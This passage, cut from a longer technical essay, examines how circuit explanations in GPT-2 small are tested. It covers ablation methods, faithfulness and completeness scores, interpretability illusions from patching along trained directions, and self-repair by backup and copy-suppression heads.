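| General damage from the intervention | Patching puts later layers in an unusual state, and the score falls whatever the heads encode | Patch from donors that differ in other ways but agree on the named variable. The score should fall only if the patch itself does damage |

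These types can overlap. A parallel path may be active all the time or may start only when the main one fails, and disabling the main path can't show which. The list will also miss mechanisms that nobody has imagined, as O'Donohue and Buchanan would point out. Still, a researcher who can't think of a rival can go through it and ask what each type would look like.

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) shows that a component's role can look different in another task. In its Colored Objects task, the model has to give the colour of an object that the prompt mentions twice. As in the indirect object task, duplicate token and induction heads detect the repetition, and the heads in the two circuits overlap significantly. Later heads use this signal to find the word to copy, whereas in the indirect object task they use it to find the word to ignore. Someone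 who had studied only the indirect object task could have described the duplicate token and induction heads as marking words to avoid, and no prompt from that task would have contradicted the description. "Marking a repeated word" fits both tasks, and the later heads determine how the network uses the mark.

### Which name or which place

The S-inhibition heads are a good case for the whole procedure because Wang and colleagues had two clear hypotheses: these heads send the name movers either the name to avoid (the token signal) or the position to avoid (the position signal). Three-name donors remove both signals, so Wang and colleagues needed other donors to tell the hypotheses apart.

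Wang and colleagues separated the position signal from the token signal by altering the donor sentences. Replacing the names with random ones, while keeping the pattern of repetition, preserves the position signal and makes the token signal irrelevant to the original sentence. Swapping the two names in the opening clause inverts the position signal and keeps the token signal. Making the indirect object the subject of the second clause, so that "Mary" is the repeated name, inverts both. Combining these changes gives every pairing of two position signals with three token signals.

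They then patched all four heads at once from each kind of donor. They used activation patching rather than path patching because the later name movers respond to the earlier ones, and path patching would have left out those interactions. The table gives the results for the original prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The two columns of predictions are idealised, assuming that the four heads provide all of the preference for "Mary", that a random signal removes it, and that an inverted signal reverses it.

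| Donor sentence | Position | Name | If only the name matters | If only the position matters | Measured logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John …, John gave | same | same | 3.55 | 3.55 | 3.55 |
| Alice and Bob …, Bob gave | same | random | 0 | 3.55 | 2.45 |
| John and Mary …, Mary gave | same | inverted | −3.55 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| John and Mary …, John gave | inverted | same | 3.55 | −3.55 | −0.99 |
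| Bob and Alice …, Bob gave | inverted | random | 0 | −3.55 | −1.96 |
| Mary and John …, Mary gave | inverted | inverted | −3.55 | −3.55 | −3.16 |

The name-only hypothesis fails badly. With random names in the same positions, the network keeps 69% of its preference, although the heads' output carries no useful name. The position-only hypothesis predicts the same score for the three rows with the same position, but their scores range from 1.77 to 3.55. It does get the sign right in every row, so a researcher who checked only which name the network preferred would have accepted it.

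This is why Wang and colleagues kept both signals in the formula 2.31 × S_pos + 0.99 × S_tok. Another rival hypothesis is that the network relies on position and uses the name only when the position is unhelpful. If so, inverting the name signal should make little difference while the position signal is intact. But inverting it lowers the score by 1.78 when the position is right and by 2.17 when it is wrong, which is much closer to what we would expect if the network added the two signals. In Chamberlin's terms, both causes were at work, and the experiment measured how much each contributed.

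All six measured values are higher than the formula predicts, by 0.14 to 0.45, and adding a constant of about 0.28 would remove most of the error. This offset could be a small preference for the right name that doesn't pass through these four heads, though the experiment can't show where it would come from.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, later tested the position signal more directly. They split the weights of each S-inhibition head into simple components, each of which can write only along a single line in the residual stream. They then replaced the output of head 8.10 with points on one of these lines and measured how much more name mover 9.9 attended to the indirect object than to the first mention of the subject. Moving the point one way made 9.9 avoid the first name in the sentence, and moving it the other way made it avoid the second, whatever the names were.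 The inserted output came from the weights, so it could not have contained a name. Random heads and other components had no such effect, which counts against the possibility that the intervention worked by damaging the model in general. The result shows that a position signal alone can steer the name movers, but it doesn't rule out an additional token signal.

Merullo and colleagues used 200 sentences, half with the indirect object first and half with the subject first. The same change to an attention head helped in one half and hurt in the other, so an average over all 200 could have made an important component look useless.

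"Position" is still ambiguous. Wang and colleagues patched the four heads from sentences with a longer beginning, in which every name came later but the distance between the two mentions of the subject stayed the same. The logit difference barely changed, from 3.56 to 3.57, so the signal is not the absolute position of the first "John". They expected the signal to be mostly the distance back from the second "John" to the first. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) instead describes the main part of the signal as an instruction to ignore either the first or the second name in the opening clause. Merullo and colleagues' results fit this description better. They also found a three-dimensional subspace in GPT-2 that indexes items by their place in a list.

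The first name in these sentences is always further from the second "John" than the second name is, so distance and order are correlated. A donor sentence with extra words between the opening names and the second "John" would separate them. If the heads pass on a distance, the name movers should attend to the wrong position and the logit difference should fall. If the heads pass on "first name" or "second name", the logit difference should stay about the same.

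## Choosing interventions and scores

The choice of donor sentences affected what Wang and colleagues could learn about the S-inhibition heads. The score of a whole circuit also depends on what researchers put in place of the heads outside it and how they turn the resulting logits into a percentage. These choices can give a wrong explanation a good score even if nobody makes a mistake in the experiment.

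### What an ablation leaves in and what it breaks

Researchers can test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the behaviour survives, or by ablating the circuit and checking whether the behaviour disappears. Ablation can mislead in both tests. If the replacement values still contain useful information, a circuit running alone appears to do more than it does. If they disrupt the network, the ablated components look more important than they are.

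Mean ablation tends to overstate how much a circuit explains. In Wang and colleagues' test, the averaged activations still carry the information that a name comes next, so the 26 heads only have to determine which of two names it is. Their score of 87% supports an explanation of how the model selects between the two names, but not of how GPT-2 small predicts that a name comes next.

Zero ablation removes that information too, but it can also disrupt later components, so a low score may mean that the circuit lacks a part or that the ablation has broken the network. When a researcher zeroes the circuit's own heads, this disruption favors the researcher's explanation because it looks like evidence that the heads are necessary.

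Resampling inserts realistic values, but these can be misleading. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined a circuit in the language model Pythia-2.8B that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. When they mean-ablated the whole model, its accuracy was about a third, the same as random guessing. When they resampled instead, its accuracy was 0%, because the donor prompt was always about an athlete from a different sport. The circuit running alone also scored 0%. This doesn't refute the circuit's discoverers, who only wanted to find where the recall happens. Causal scrubbing, a method for testing whole explanations, still uses resampling because it keeps activations closer to their usual distribution.

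Another option, optimal ablation, replaces the output of each head outside the circuit with a learned constant. The researcher trains these constants to bring the circuit's predictions as close as possible to the full network's. A constant can't contain anything about the names in a particular sentence. But because the constants are trained for the circuit under test, even a poor circuit is tested with the constants that favour it most.

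### Six choices that change the score

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. The studies differed in six choices:

- how finely to divide the network, for example into layers, heads or neurons;
- whether to ablate a node, a single edge, or a whole path from input to output;
- which value to insert;
- whether to ablate at every token position or only at some;
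- whether to remove information from a normal run or restore it to a run on an altered prompt;
- whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it.

They then varied several of these for the indirect object circuit. The published explanation specifies edges, meaning which heads send information to which, but Wang and colleagues had scored it by ablating nodes, so a head in the circuit could still influence later components through routes that aren't in the explanation. Ablating edges gave substantially higher scores. Ablating edges at specific token positions, which matches the explanation best, gave a median well over 100%. A score above 100% means that the circuit's output favors the right name more strongly than the full network's does, so the explanation is probably missing something that weakens this effect. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, though for edges the difference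 could have been chance. Across the combinations, scores ranged from below 0%, where the circuit's output favors the wrong name, to above 100%.

The score also rose steadily with the number of three-name sentences in the average. Wang and colleagues used about seven per template, and an average over so few probably still contains traces of particular names. Prompts that mention the subject first scored higher than those that mention the indirect object first.

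The order of the arithmetic also affected the score. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences of the circuit and of the network, then divided the circuit's average by the network's. Miller and colleagues also calculated a percentage for each prompt and averaged the percentages, which gave a much higher figure. For example, if the network's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 0.5, the ratio of the averages is 85%, but the average of the ratios (75% and 500%) is about 288%. Some real prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent, which must come from dividing by numbers near zero and means little. However, the scores for the middle half of the prompts also spanned up to 50 percentage points, so the circuit matches the network on average but not on many individual prompts.

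Another of their case studies was a circuit that completes Python documentation in a small four-layer model. Its discoverers had tested it by resampling nodes. Miller and colleagues say the discoverers might have trusted it significantly less if they had resampled edges, and more if they had mean-ablated edges.

These comparisons don't show which score is right, so Miller and colleagues studied tiny transformers compiled from known programs. One of them outputs, at each position, the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only information about position. Zeroing the edge destroys this information, so the correct circuit under zero ablation must include the edge. Resampling preserves the information because positions are the same in every input, so the correct circuit under resampling can omit the edge. Earlier researchers had tested three automated circuit-finding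 methods, all based on resampling, against an answer key based on zero ablation, and the methods had seemed to fail. With an answer key based on resampling, and with two of the methods adapted to work on edges, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

Miller and colleagues concluded that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until researchers specify the ablation and the score. Later work partly accounts for this. *MIB* scores circuits at a range of sizes, and *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* reports results for several ablations side by side.

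### One circuit under three ablations

The table gives the scores from *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* for the 26 heads and for a circuit of 402 edges found by ACDC. ACDC is an automated method that tests edges one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full network.

| Replacement for everything outside the circuit | 26 heads, found by hand | 402 edges, found by ACDC |
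|---|---|---|
| Average over three-name sentences | 0.956 | 1.167 |
| Activations from one three-name sentence | 0.644 | 0.887 |
| Learned constants | 0.906 | 0.869 |

The manual circuit looks nearly perfect under mean ablation and mediocre under resampling. The ranking changes as well. With averages or learned constants, the manual circuit is closer to 1, and with resampling ACDC's is. ACDC normally selects its edges by resampling, which may help it there. (A score near 1 also doesn't mean that the circuit repeats the network's mistakes, and under mean ablation the manual circuit reproduces only 15% of them.)

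These numbers are on a different scale from the original 87%, which was the circuit's logit difference divided by the network's. The newer score is

(circuit − empty) / (network − empty),

where "empty" is the logit difference after ablating the circuit as well, in the same way. This stops a circuit from getting credit for whatever the ablated network does on its own.

However, the change of scale can't explain why mean ablation now gives 0.956. Subtracting a positive baseline lowers the score of a circuit whose logit difference is smaller than the full network's. Rescaling would raise 0.87 to 0.956 only if the empty circuit had a logit difference of about −7, which is implausible for a network that has lost its information about the names. The larger reference set is a more likely cause. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* averaged over 128 three-name sentences instead of about seven, and Miller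 and colleagues had found that larger sets raise the score.

### Thousands of defensible analyses

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied many choices at once. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic, and Mahale wanted to know whether two competent analysts using the same tool would file compatible statements about one model.

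Mahale registered the plan before running the main experiment. The plan combined seven automated methods of finding circuits with seven kinds of ablation, four kinds of altered prompt, four scores, three thresholds for choosing the circuit's size, two versions of the prompts and five random samples of prompts. Every option came from a published implementation. One method crashed, which left 15,840 of the 18,480 planned specifications. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that passed the threshold. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short claim, such as "early layers, distributed", stating where in the network most of the circuit lies and its size class.

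Two randomly chosen specifications led to different claims 73.2% of the time. The most common claim (41.1%) was that the behaviour comes from many components in the early layers, and the next (28.5%) was that it comes from a few components in the late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their edges.

The figure of 73.2% probably overstates how often two careful analysts would disagree, as the controls show.

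| Held fixed | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| The score | 59.4% |
| The circuit's size | 27.5% |
| The circuit's size, with size also left out of the claim | 27.1% |

The circuits had between 10 and 10,000 edges out of 32,491, so it isn't surprising that their descriptions differed. Their accuracy also rose with size, from 51% to 95%. The 10-edge circuits probably do little better than chance at choosing between two names, but they accounted for 2,492 of the 7,561 claims. A careful analyst would reject such a circuit even if the threshold rule allowed it. However, the 27.5% average includes the largest circuits, which all received the same claim. Among circuits of up to 2,000 edges, between 34% and 58% of same-size pairs disagreed.

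To test whether the circuits only look different and do the same thing, Mahale checked whether they were right on the same prompts. They agreed hardly more often than expected from their accuracies alone. However, the study has a single author and covers one model and one task, and as of August 2026 a planned replication on Pythia-160m had not been run. The circuits it covers also came from automated searches, so it isn't direct evidence against the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand.

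### Patching along a single direction

Finer interventions bring a different risk. Many researchers think that a network stores a piece of information as a direction in its activations, mixed in with others, so they patch only along that direction. If h is the original activation and v is a vector of length one, the patched activation is

h + ((h_donor − h) · v) v.

Distributed alignment search trains the direction v until the patch changes the output as the hypothesis predicts. A patch that works is therefore weak evidence for the hypothesis, because v was trained to make it work.

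*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* by Makelov, Lange and Nanda describes how such a patch can succeed by a route that the network doesn't use. Their smallest example takes a number x, computes the hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third, which is just x. The first value has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0, so the third alone determines the output. Suppose the input is 1 and the donor's input is 5.

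| What the researcher patches | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third value | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First value | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second value | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second values together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Direction halfway between first and second, (0.71, 0.71, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch produces the donor's answer even though it doesn't change the third value. The first value differs between the inputs, and patching along the tilted direction puts half of that difference into the second value, which the network never changes by itself. Replacing the first and second values completely has no effect, which reveals the problem.

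Makelov and colleagues got a similar result in GPT-2 small when they searched for the position signal in the MLP of layer 8. This MLP lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, and Wang and colleagues had found it unimportant. Patching along a trained direction, using donor prompts with the two opening names swapped, lowered the logit difference by 46.7% on average, while patching the whole MLP raised it by 8%. At least 2,304 of the MLP's 3,072 dimensions can't affect anything later in the network, and when the researchers removed that part of the direction, the effect fell to 13.5%. They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

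A trained direction in the residual stream after layer 8 passed the same checks. Patching along it lowered the logit difference by 140.7%, enough to reverse the network's preference. The reduction was 127.5% after removing the part of the direction that doesn't affect the name movers' queries, and 123.6% when the whole stream was patched.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They tested the third value in the small network, which everyone agrees is the real route, by removing the ineffective part of its direction. What remains is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the right answer. They argue that real representations will generally overlap with dimensions that have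 no effect later in the network, and that there is nothing wrong with this.

The 1.8 comes from using the shortened vector without rescaling it. Rescaling it to length one, as the patching formula requires, changes the output to 5, and the third value passes. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would widen the gap, but in this network it closes the gap. The halfway direction then passes too, so the test can't distinguish the real route from the false one here. The small network is a poor place to settle the dispute anyway. As Makelov and colleagues point out, rotating its three hidden values swaps the real and false directions, whereas in GPT-2 a similar rotation would have to mix the MLP with the residual stream.

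Wu and colleagues also object that patching the MLP direction made the network choose the wrong name in at most 4.2% of cases, compared with about 85% in one of their own studies. They conclude that the search had found nothing. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so a component matters if patching it removes almost half of the preference, even if this rarely flips the answer.

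When testing a circuit claim, whether the unpatched network uses the route matters more than the name. The whole-MLP patch suggests that it doesn't, so the 46.7% is not evidence that this MLP carries the position signal. The MLP might contain two signals that always cancel, but then nearly every MLP between two communicating components would have to as well, which Makelov and colleagues find implausible.

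*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) extended the worry to patching in general. Interventions often produce activations outside the usual distribution, which can be harmless or can activate pathways that ordinary inputs never use. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 small to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways stayed inactive on every benchmark prompt. On a task about "he" and "she", 81% to 100% of the successful patches from alignment search worked mainly through the planted pathways when those pathways activated neurons beyond their normal ranges. Measuring how far the patched activations lay from ordinary ones didn't help identify the misleading patches, which on that task tended to be closer to normal than the genuine ones.

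In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, however, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on unusual activity in later neurons. When Liu and Chen kept the search from using the directions that carry the information in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of its successes on a grammar task depended on such activity. Their check can miss pathways that keep each neuron within its normal range. They also intervened on the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues expected less trouble, so the low rate in GPT-2 doesn't contradict the result for its MLP.

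### What to fix first and what to vary later

The claim being tested determines some of these choices. If an explanation names edges at particular token positions, the researcher should ablate edges position by position, leaving intact only those it names. Miller and colleagues advise using zero ablation when the claim includes how the network decides to output a name, and mean ablation when the claim is about which name it picks.

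Other choices have no right answer, so the researcher should write them down before seeing any score. They include the donor sentences and how many to average, the formula for the score, the size of the circuit, and the result that would count against the explanation. Anyone who plans to patch along a trained direction should also state in advance what effect they expect from patching the whole component.

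Afterwards the researcher should keep the circuit fixed and vary every other choice that another competent person might have made differently. For the 26 heads, that means trying the other ablations and new donors, scoring each order of the two names separately, and checking the spread across individual prompts. A trained direction also needs a comparison with random weights. A drop in the score doesn't necessarily make the claim false. The gap between 0.956 and 0.644 could mean that the averages supply something the circuit lacks, or that activations from another sentence interfere with heads that work well on their own. Trying donors that differ from the original prompt in only one respect would help distinguish these explanations.

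Mahale suggests reporting the share of defensible specifications that lead to the most common claim, and accepting the claim only if that share is at least 80%. In Mahale's grid, the share was 41.1%. Reports also need to state how many specifications gave no claim, which was more than half of them in that grid.

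## Looking for missing components

Faithfulness measures only how well the intact circuit matches the network. If a network can do a task in two ways, a circuit that contains only one of them can match the network perfectly. Wang and colleagues therefore added two criteria. Completeness tests whether the circuit lacks parts the network uses, and minimality tests whether it has parts it doesn't need.

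### Two circuits joined by OR

Wang and colleagues explain the criteria with an imaginary network M that contains two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂. Both run on every input, and an OR combines their results, so the output is right if at least one works. Each circuit is a chain, so removing any part breaks it. Suppose the logit difference is 4 when at least one circuit works and 0 when neither does.

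A researcher who has found only C₁ gets F(M) = 4 and F(C₁) = 4. The faithfulness gap is 0, the best possible score, although half of the mechanism is missing. Completeness repeats the comparison after damage. The researcher chooses a set K of the circuit's parts, removes it from both the circuit and the full network, and calculates the incompleteness score

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|,

where C \ K is the circuit without the parts in K. The circuit is complete if this score is small for every possible K.

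| Claimed circuit | Parts removed (K) | F(C \ K) | F(M \ K) | Incompleteness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C₁ | None | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| C₁ | All of C₁ | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| C₁ and C₂ | All of C₁ | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| C₁ and C₂ | Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing C₁ leaves the claimed circuit empty, but the network still has C₂ and still answers correctly.

Minimality requires that for every part v of the circuit there is some set K of other parts for which

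|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

is large. (The main text of the paper misprints this formula, and a figure caption has the correct one.) Take the circuit that contains both C₁ and C₂, and let v be a part of C₁. Removing v alone changes nothing, because C₂ covers for it. If K is C₂, removing v as well takes the score from 4 to 0, so v counts as necessary. Without the freedom to choose K, every redundant part would look useless.

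Minimality is much easier to pass than completeness because it needs only one K that works, which the researcher picks, while completeness must hold for every K.

### Twenty-six heads under damage

The backup name movers are the real counterpart of C₂. When Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers, the backups did much of the compensating that limited the drop in the network's performance to 5%. The negative name movers also pushed less strongly against the right name, and head 10.7 began to favour it.

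To test completeness properly, Wang and colleagues would have had to try every subset of the 26 heads, of which there are about 67 million. They sampled instead. They tried ten random subsets, then each class of heads as a whole, and found only small incompleteness scores. Then they searched greedily for bad cases. The search started with an empty K, drew ten of the remaining heads at random, added the one with the largest effect to K, and repeated this. It found sets with incompleteness scores of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the network's original logit difference. (This has nothing to do with the circuit's 87% faithfulness score.)

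The sets mix heads from different classes. For example, one consists of a negative name mover, an induction head and both previous token heads. Wang and colleagues could not interpret the sets and left them for future work, so readers cannot tell from the paper which components the circuit lacks.

The random subsets were a weak test. They contained 13 of the 26 heads on average, and removing that many may damage the circuit and the network so badly that both score near zero.

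The result for whole classes is also less reassuring than it sounds. According to an appendix table, the circuit scores 2.11 without its three name movers. The full network would score about 3.38 after a 5% drop, which makes the gap about 1.3. The table starts the circuit at 2.62 instead of 3.10 and doesn't explain why. If the circuit started at 3.10 and lost the same amount, the gap would still be about 0.8, compared with 0.46 when nothing is removed.

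There is also some doubt about the greedy search. Wang and colleagues say that it maximised the incompleteness score, but the printed algorithm picks the head whose removal most changes the circuit's own score, without using the full network. If they ran it as printed, a search guided by the incompleteness score might find sets with higher scores.

The circuit passed the minimality test, since removing any one of its heads changed the score by at least 1% of the network's logit difference for some set K of other heads already removed. The effects range from 37% for the duplicate token head 0.1 to about 1% for the backup heads 9.0 and 11.9. It would take a formal test to tell whether 1% is more than chance. Removing name mover 9.6 when the other two name movers were already gone raised the circuit's score from 1.91 to 2.11. The head still passed, as the formula ignores the direction of a change,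 so a head can count as necessary because the circuit does better without it.

### A smaller circuit with a better score

Wang and colleagues also scored a naive circuit made up of the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads, two induction heads, two duplicate token heads and the two previous token heads. These 13 heads are half of the full circuit and include none of its backup or negative name movers. The naive circuit's faithfulness gap was 0.1, against 0.46 for the full circuit.

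The likely reason is that the smaller circuit's omissions cancel out. In the appendix table, removing the two negative heads from the full circuit raises its score from 2.62 to 4.07, which is too high. Leaving out the backup heads and some of the earlier heads lowers the score again.

The naive circuit did worse than the full circuit when Wang and colleagues removed random subsets or whole classes of components. After these removals, the network kept much more of its logit difference than the naive circuit did. The greedy search, however, found similarly large incompleteness scores for both circuits.

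A small faithfulness gap is hardly evidence that a circuit is complete, because a small gap is about as probable when components are missing as when they aren't. A circuit that lacked ten heads known to affect the output got a better faithfulness score than one that included them. A large gap does show that either the circuit lacks something or the ablation has done damage.

The greedy result is harder to interpret. Both circuits may lack important parts, but a thorough search might find a set that fails the test for almost any circuit much smaller than its network. Wang and colleagues had no circuit that passed, so we don't know how strict the test is.

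### Open questions about the circuit

Incompleteness scores can't show whether the MLP layers matter, because these layers keep running on both sides of the comparison. Ablating any one MLP layer after the first makes little difference, but ablating all of them reverses the network's preference. This looks like redundancy again, with several layers able to compensate for one another. A researcher who ablated only one layer at a time would conclude that MLPs don't matter.

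The other gaps that Wang and colleagues admitted, such as the S-inhibition heads' attention and the unchecked weights of the duplicate token and induction heads, concern parts already in the circuit, so a circuit could have all of these gaps and still be complete. The evidence is weakest for heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, which they call fuzzy because these heads also attend to other words. Head 0.10 did not show up as a duplicate token head on random sequences, although on ordinary text it does attend to earlier occurrences of a repeated name.

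### Self-repair in other models

Wang and colleagues wondered whether compensation occurs outside their special case. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found it in a language model with 7 billion parameters from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's direct and total effects. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes when researchers replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and let the later layers respond.

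For most layers and prompts, ablating a layer had a smaller total effect than direct effect, although the total should be at least as large because later layers may depend on the ablated one. For example, when McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more than it had in the intact model. Some late MLP layers that normally lower the score of the leading answer also lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. McGrath and colleagues called the takeover by other attention layers the Hydra effect.

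DeepMind trained this model without dropout, which Wang and colleagues had proposed as the cause of the backup heads. Self-repair therefore does not require dropout, though dropout could still have contributed to it in GPT-2.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers and factual prompts to single heads and ordinary text. They resample-ablated heads in several families of models, in most cases over a million tokens of text, and calculated

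self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE,

where Δlogit is the change in the logit of the correct next token and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, then self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

For many heads in the later layers, subsequent components compensated for the head's removal on the tokens where its direct effect was strongest. The compensation was usually partial and varied a lot from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head.

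Part of the compensation for an ablated head comes from layer normalisation, which divides the final residual stream by a factor proportional to its length. The output of a head that helps predict the right token often points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, so ablating the head makes the stream shorter. The network then divides by a smaller number, which makes everything that remains larger. If the original factor was 2% larger than the new one, a logit of 10 rises to 10.2 although no remaining component has changed what it does. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that this offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers.

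Another part of self-repair comes from neurons that partly cancel what an earlier component writes. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron responds to the head by subtracting 0.7, leaving a net contribution of 0.3. Ablating the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3, and the formula gives 0.7 of self-repair. Rushing and Nanda found that a few such neurons often account for much of the repair in the last MLP layer, but the neurons differed from prompt to prompt.

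Rushing and Nanda also reconsidered the backup name movers. On more general text, these heads sometimes move names even without ablation. In the indirect object task, they also moved names when given the residual stream that the earlier name movers read. This suggests that both groups respond to the same signal, and that the earlier heads act first and indicate that the name has been moved. If so, "backup" describes how these heads behave on this task rather than a specialised kind of head. Rushing and Nanda present this as speculative, and mention that previous token and induction heads don't seem to get repaired in this way.

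Networks usually repair only part of the damage from an ablation, which is somewhat reassuring for circuit research. A few components matter far more than the rest, so an ablation that underestimates their importance will usually still detect them. Components near the threshold could be misclassified.

### Negative name movers as copy suppression

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues) bases its account of the negative name movers on a study of how head 10.7 behaves on ordinary web text. The head attends to the earlier occurrence of the word the network is predicting and lowers that word's score. For example, after "All's fair in love and", it lowers the score of "love".

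The first check used the head's weights. For 85% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most. For 96%, a query representing the predicted token matches that token's own key better than any other key.

Then they removed everything else that the head does. At each position they kept the head's output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the network was predicting most strongly, and from that output only the part that lowers the score of the token in question. They replaced the rest with its average. To score the result, they measured how far the network's predictions moved from normal (D_kept) and how far they moved when they averaged out the head's entire direct effect (D_all). The share explained is

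1 − D_kept / D_all,

which came to 76.9%. Almost a quarter of the head's effect therefore remains unexplained, and they don't say exactly when or how strongly the head acts. Still, this is a much more general test than Wang and colleagues could run on sentences with two names.

Copy suppression also explains part of the self-repair in the indirect object task. When the name movers no longer predict "Mary", the negative heads suppress it less. McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers and added up the changes in every later head's contribution. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total change.

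The eight backup heads attend less to a name when the name movers copy it, whereas the negative heads attend to it more. Without the name movers, the backup heads therefore attend more to "Mary" and raise its score. Oddly, most of them hardly depend on the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the score of "Mary". They must react to something else in that output, which McDougall and colleagues could not identify.

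Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads hedge the network's predictions, and copy suppression is compatible with that guess. So is the finding that removing the direct effect of head 10.7 makes GPT-2 small go from slightly overconfident to underconfident. McDougall and colleagues caution that the head may improve calibration without that being the reason training produced it.

### A spare part or a counterweight

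The name "backup" suggests a component that stays idle until the main one fails. A rival hypothesis is that the backup always responds to the main component by opposing it, so ablating the main component only removes that opposition. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) points out that an ordinary ablation can't distinguish the two hypotheses, because it measures the response at a single point.

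They therefore removed the signal gradually. In four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found one or two neurons that carry about half of the model's judgement on whether a statement is true. They then set the strength λ of that signal to 1 (normal), 0 (absent), −1 (reversed) and values in between, and measured how much each later component contributed to the judgement. An idle spare should do nothing until the signal gets weak enough and then start to contribute. A counterweight should follow a straight line,

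E(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" is its contribution without the signal and γ is negative. If own is 1 and γ is −2, for instance, the component contributes −1 in the intact model, 1 when the signal is absent and 3 when it is reversed.

Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to the results at three strengths and predicted the results at two others, with a median error of 9% of each component's range. Of the 81 components the signal could reach, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. In the indirect object circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed a line, and all seven were counterweights.

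This favours a standing response over a switch, but the evidence has limits. Ahmad and colleagues chose the components in the larger models because their weights promote or suppress words for "true" and "false". They claim the relationship is linear only between −1 and 1, and say another smooth curve might fit as well. Three of the ten heads in GPT-2 small did not follow the law. Ahmad and colleagues also attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined to normalisation, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%, but the two studies used different tasks and measures.

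Other recent evidence suggests that compensation depends on what the ablated part computes. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares ablations in a vision model with disturbances of the same size that are unrelated to what the removed block computed, and reports that compensation depends on content, not size. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that, in initial experiments on GPT-2 small, further training on the indirect object task increased the self-repair of head 9.9.

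If the backup heads always respond to the name movers, they belong in the circuit even though ablating them in the intact network has little effect. The explanation should then also include how the name movers influence them.

### Why a search can stop at one path

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, trace incomplete circuits mainly to OR gates like the one in the imaginary network. Most automated searches use noising, which replaces activations in a normal run with those from an altered prompt. If such a search replaces C₁ first, the output stays right and the search discards C₁. If it then replaces C₂ as well, the output becomes wrong, so it keeps C₂. Only the order of replacement determines which of the two components it keeps.

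Denoising starts from the altered prompt and restores normal activations. Restoring either C₁ or C₂ alone brings back the right answer, so the search finds both. But denoising misses two parts that must work together, because restoring only one has no effect. Chen and colleagues run both kinds of search and compare the results. Connections that only denoising finds belong to OR gates, those that only noising finds belong to AND gates, and those that both find have effects that add together. The comparison misclassifies some connections unless the two searches are equally strict.

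Denoising would probably miss the backup name movers. They contribute little in a normal run, so restoring their normal activations would have little effect. A researcher can find them only by disabling the name movers and seeing what changes.

Chen and colleagues also measure completeness with less compute, by removing the whole circuit and checking how badly the network performs without it. In the imaginary network, this exposes C₁. In GPT-2 small, the naive circuit would probably pass this test, because removing it also removes the S-inhibition heads, which leaves the backup heads without the information about which name to copy. The missing heads show up only when K includes the name movers but not the S-inhibition heads.

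### Searching for what is missing

A researcher should start with subsets based on the explanation: each class of heads on its own, combinations of classes that do the same step, and the whole circuit. Random subsets are worth adding if they vary in size, since small ones leave enough of the network working for a difference to show.

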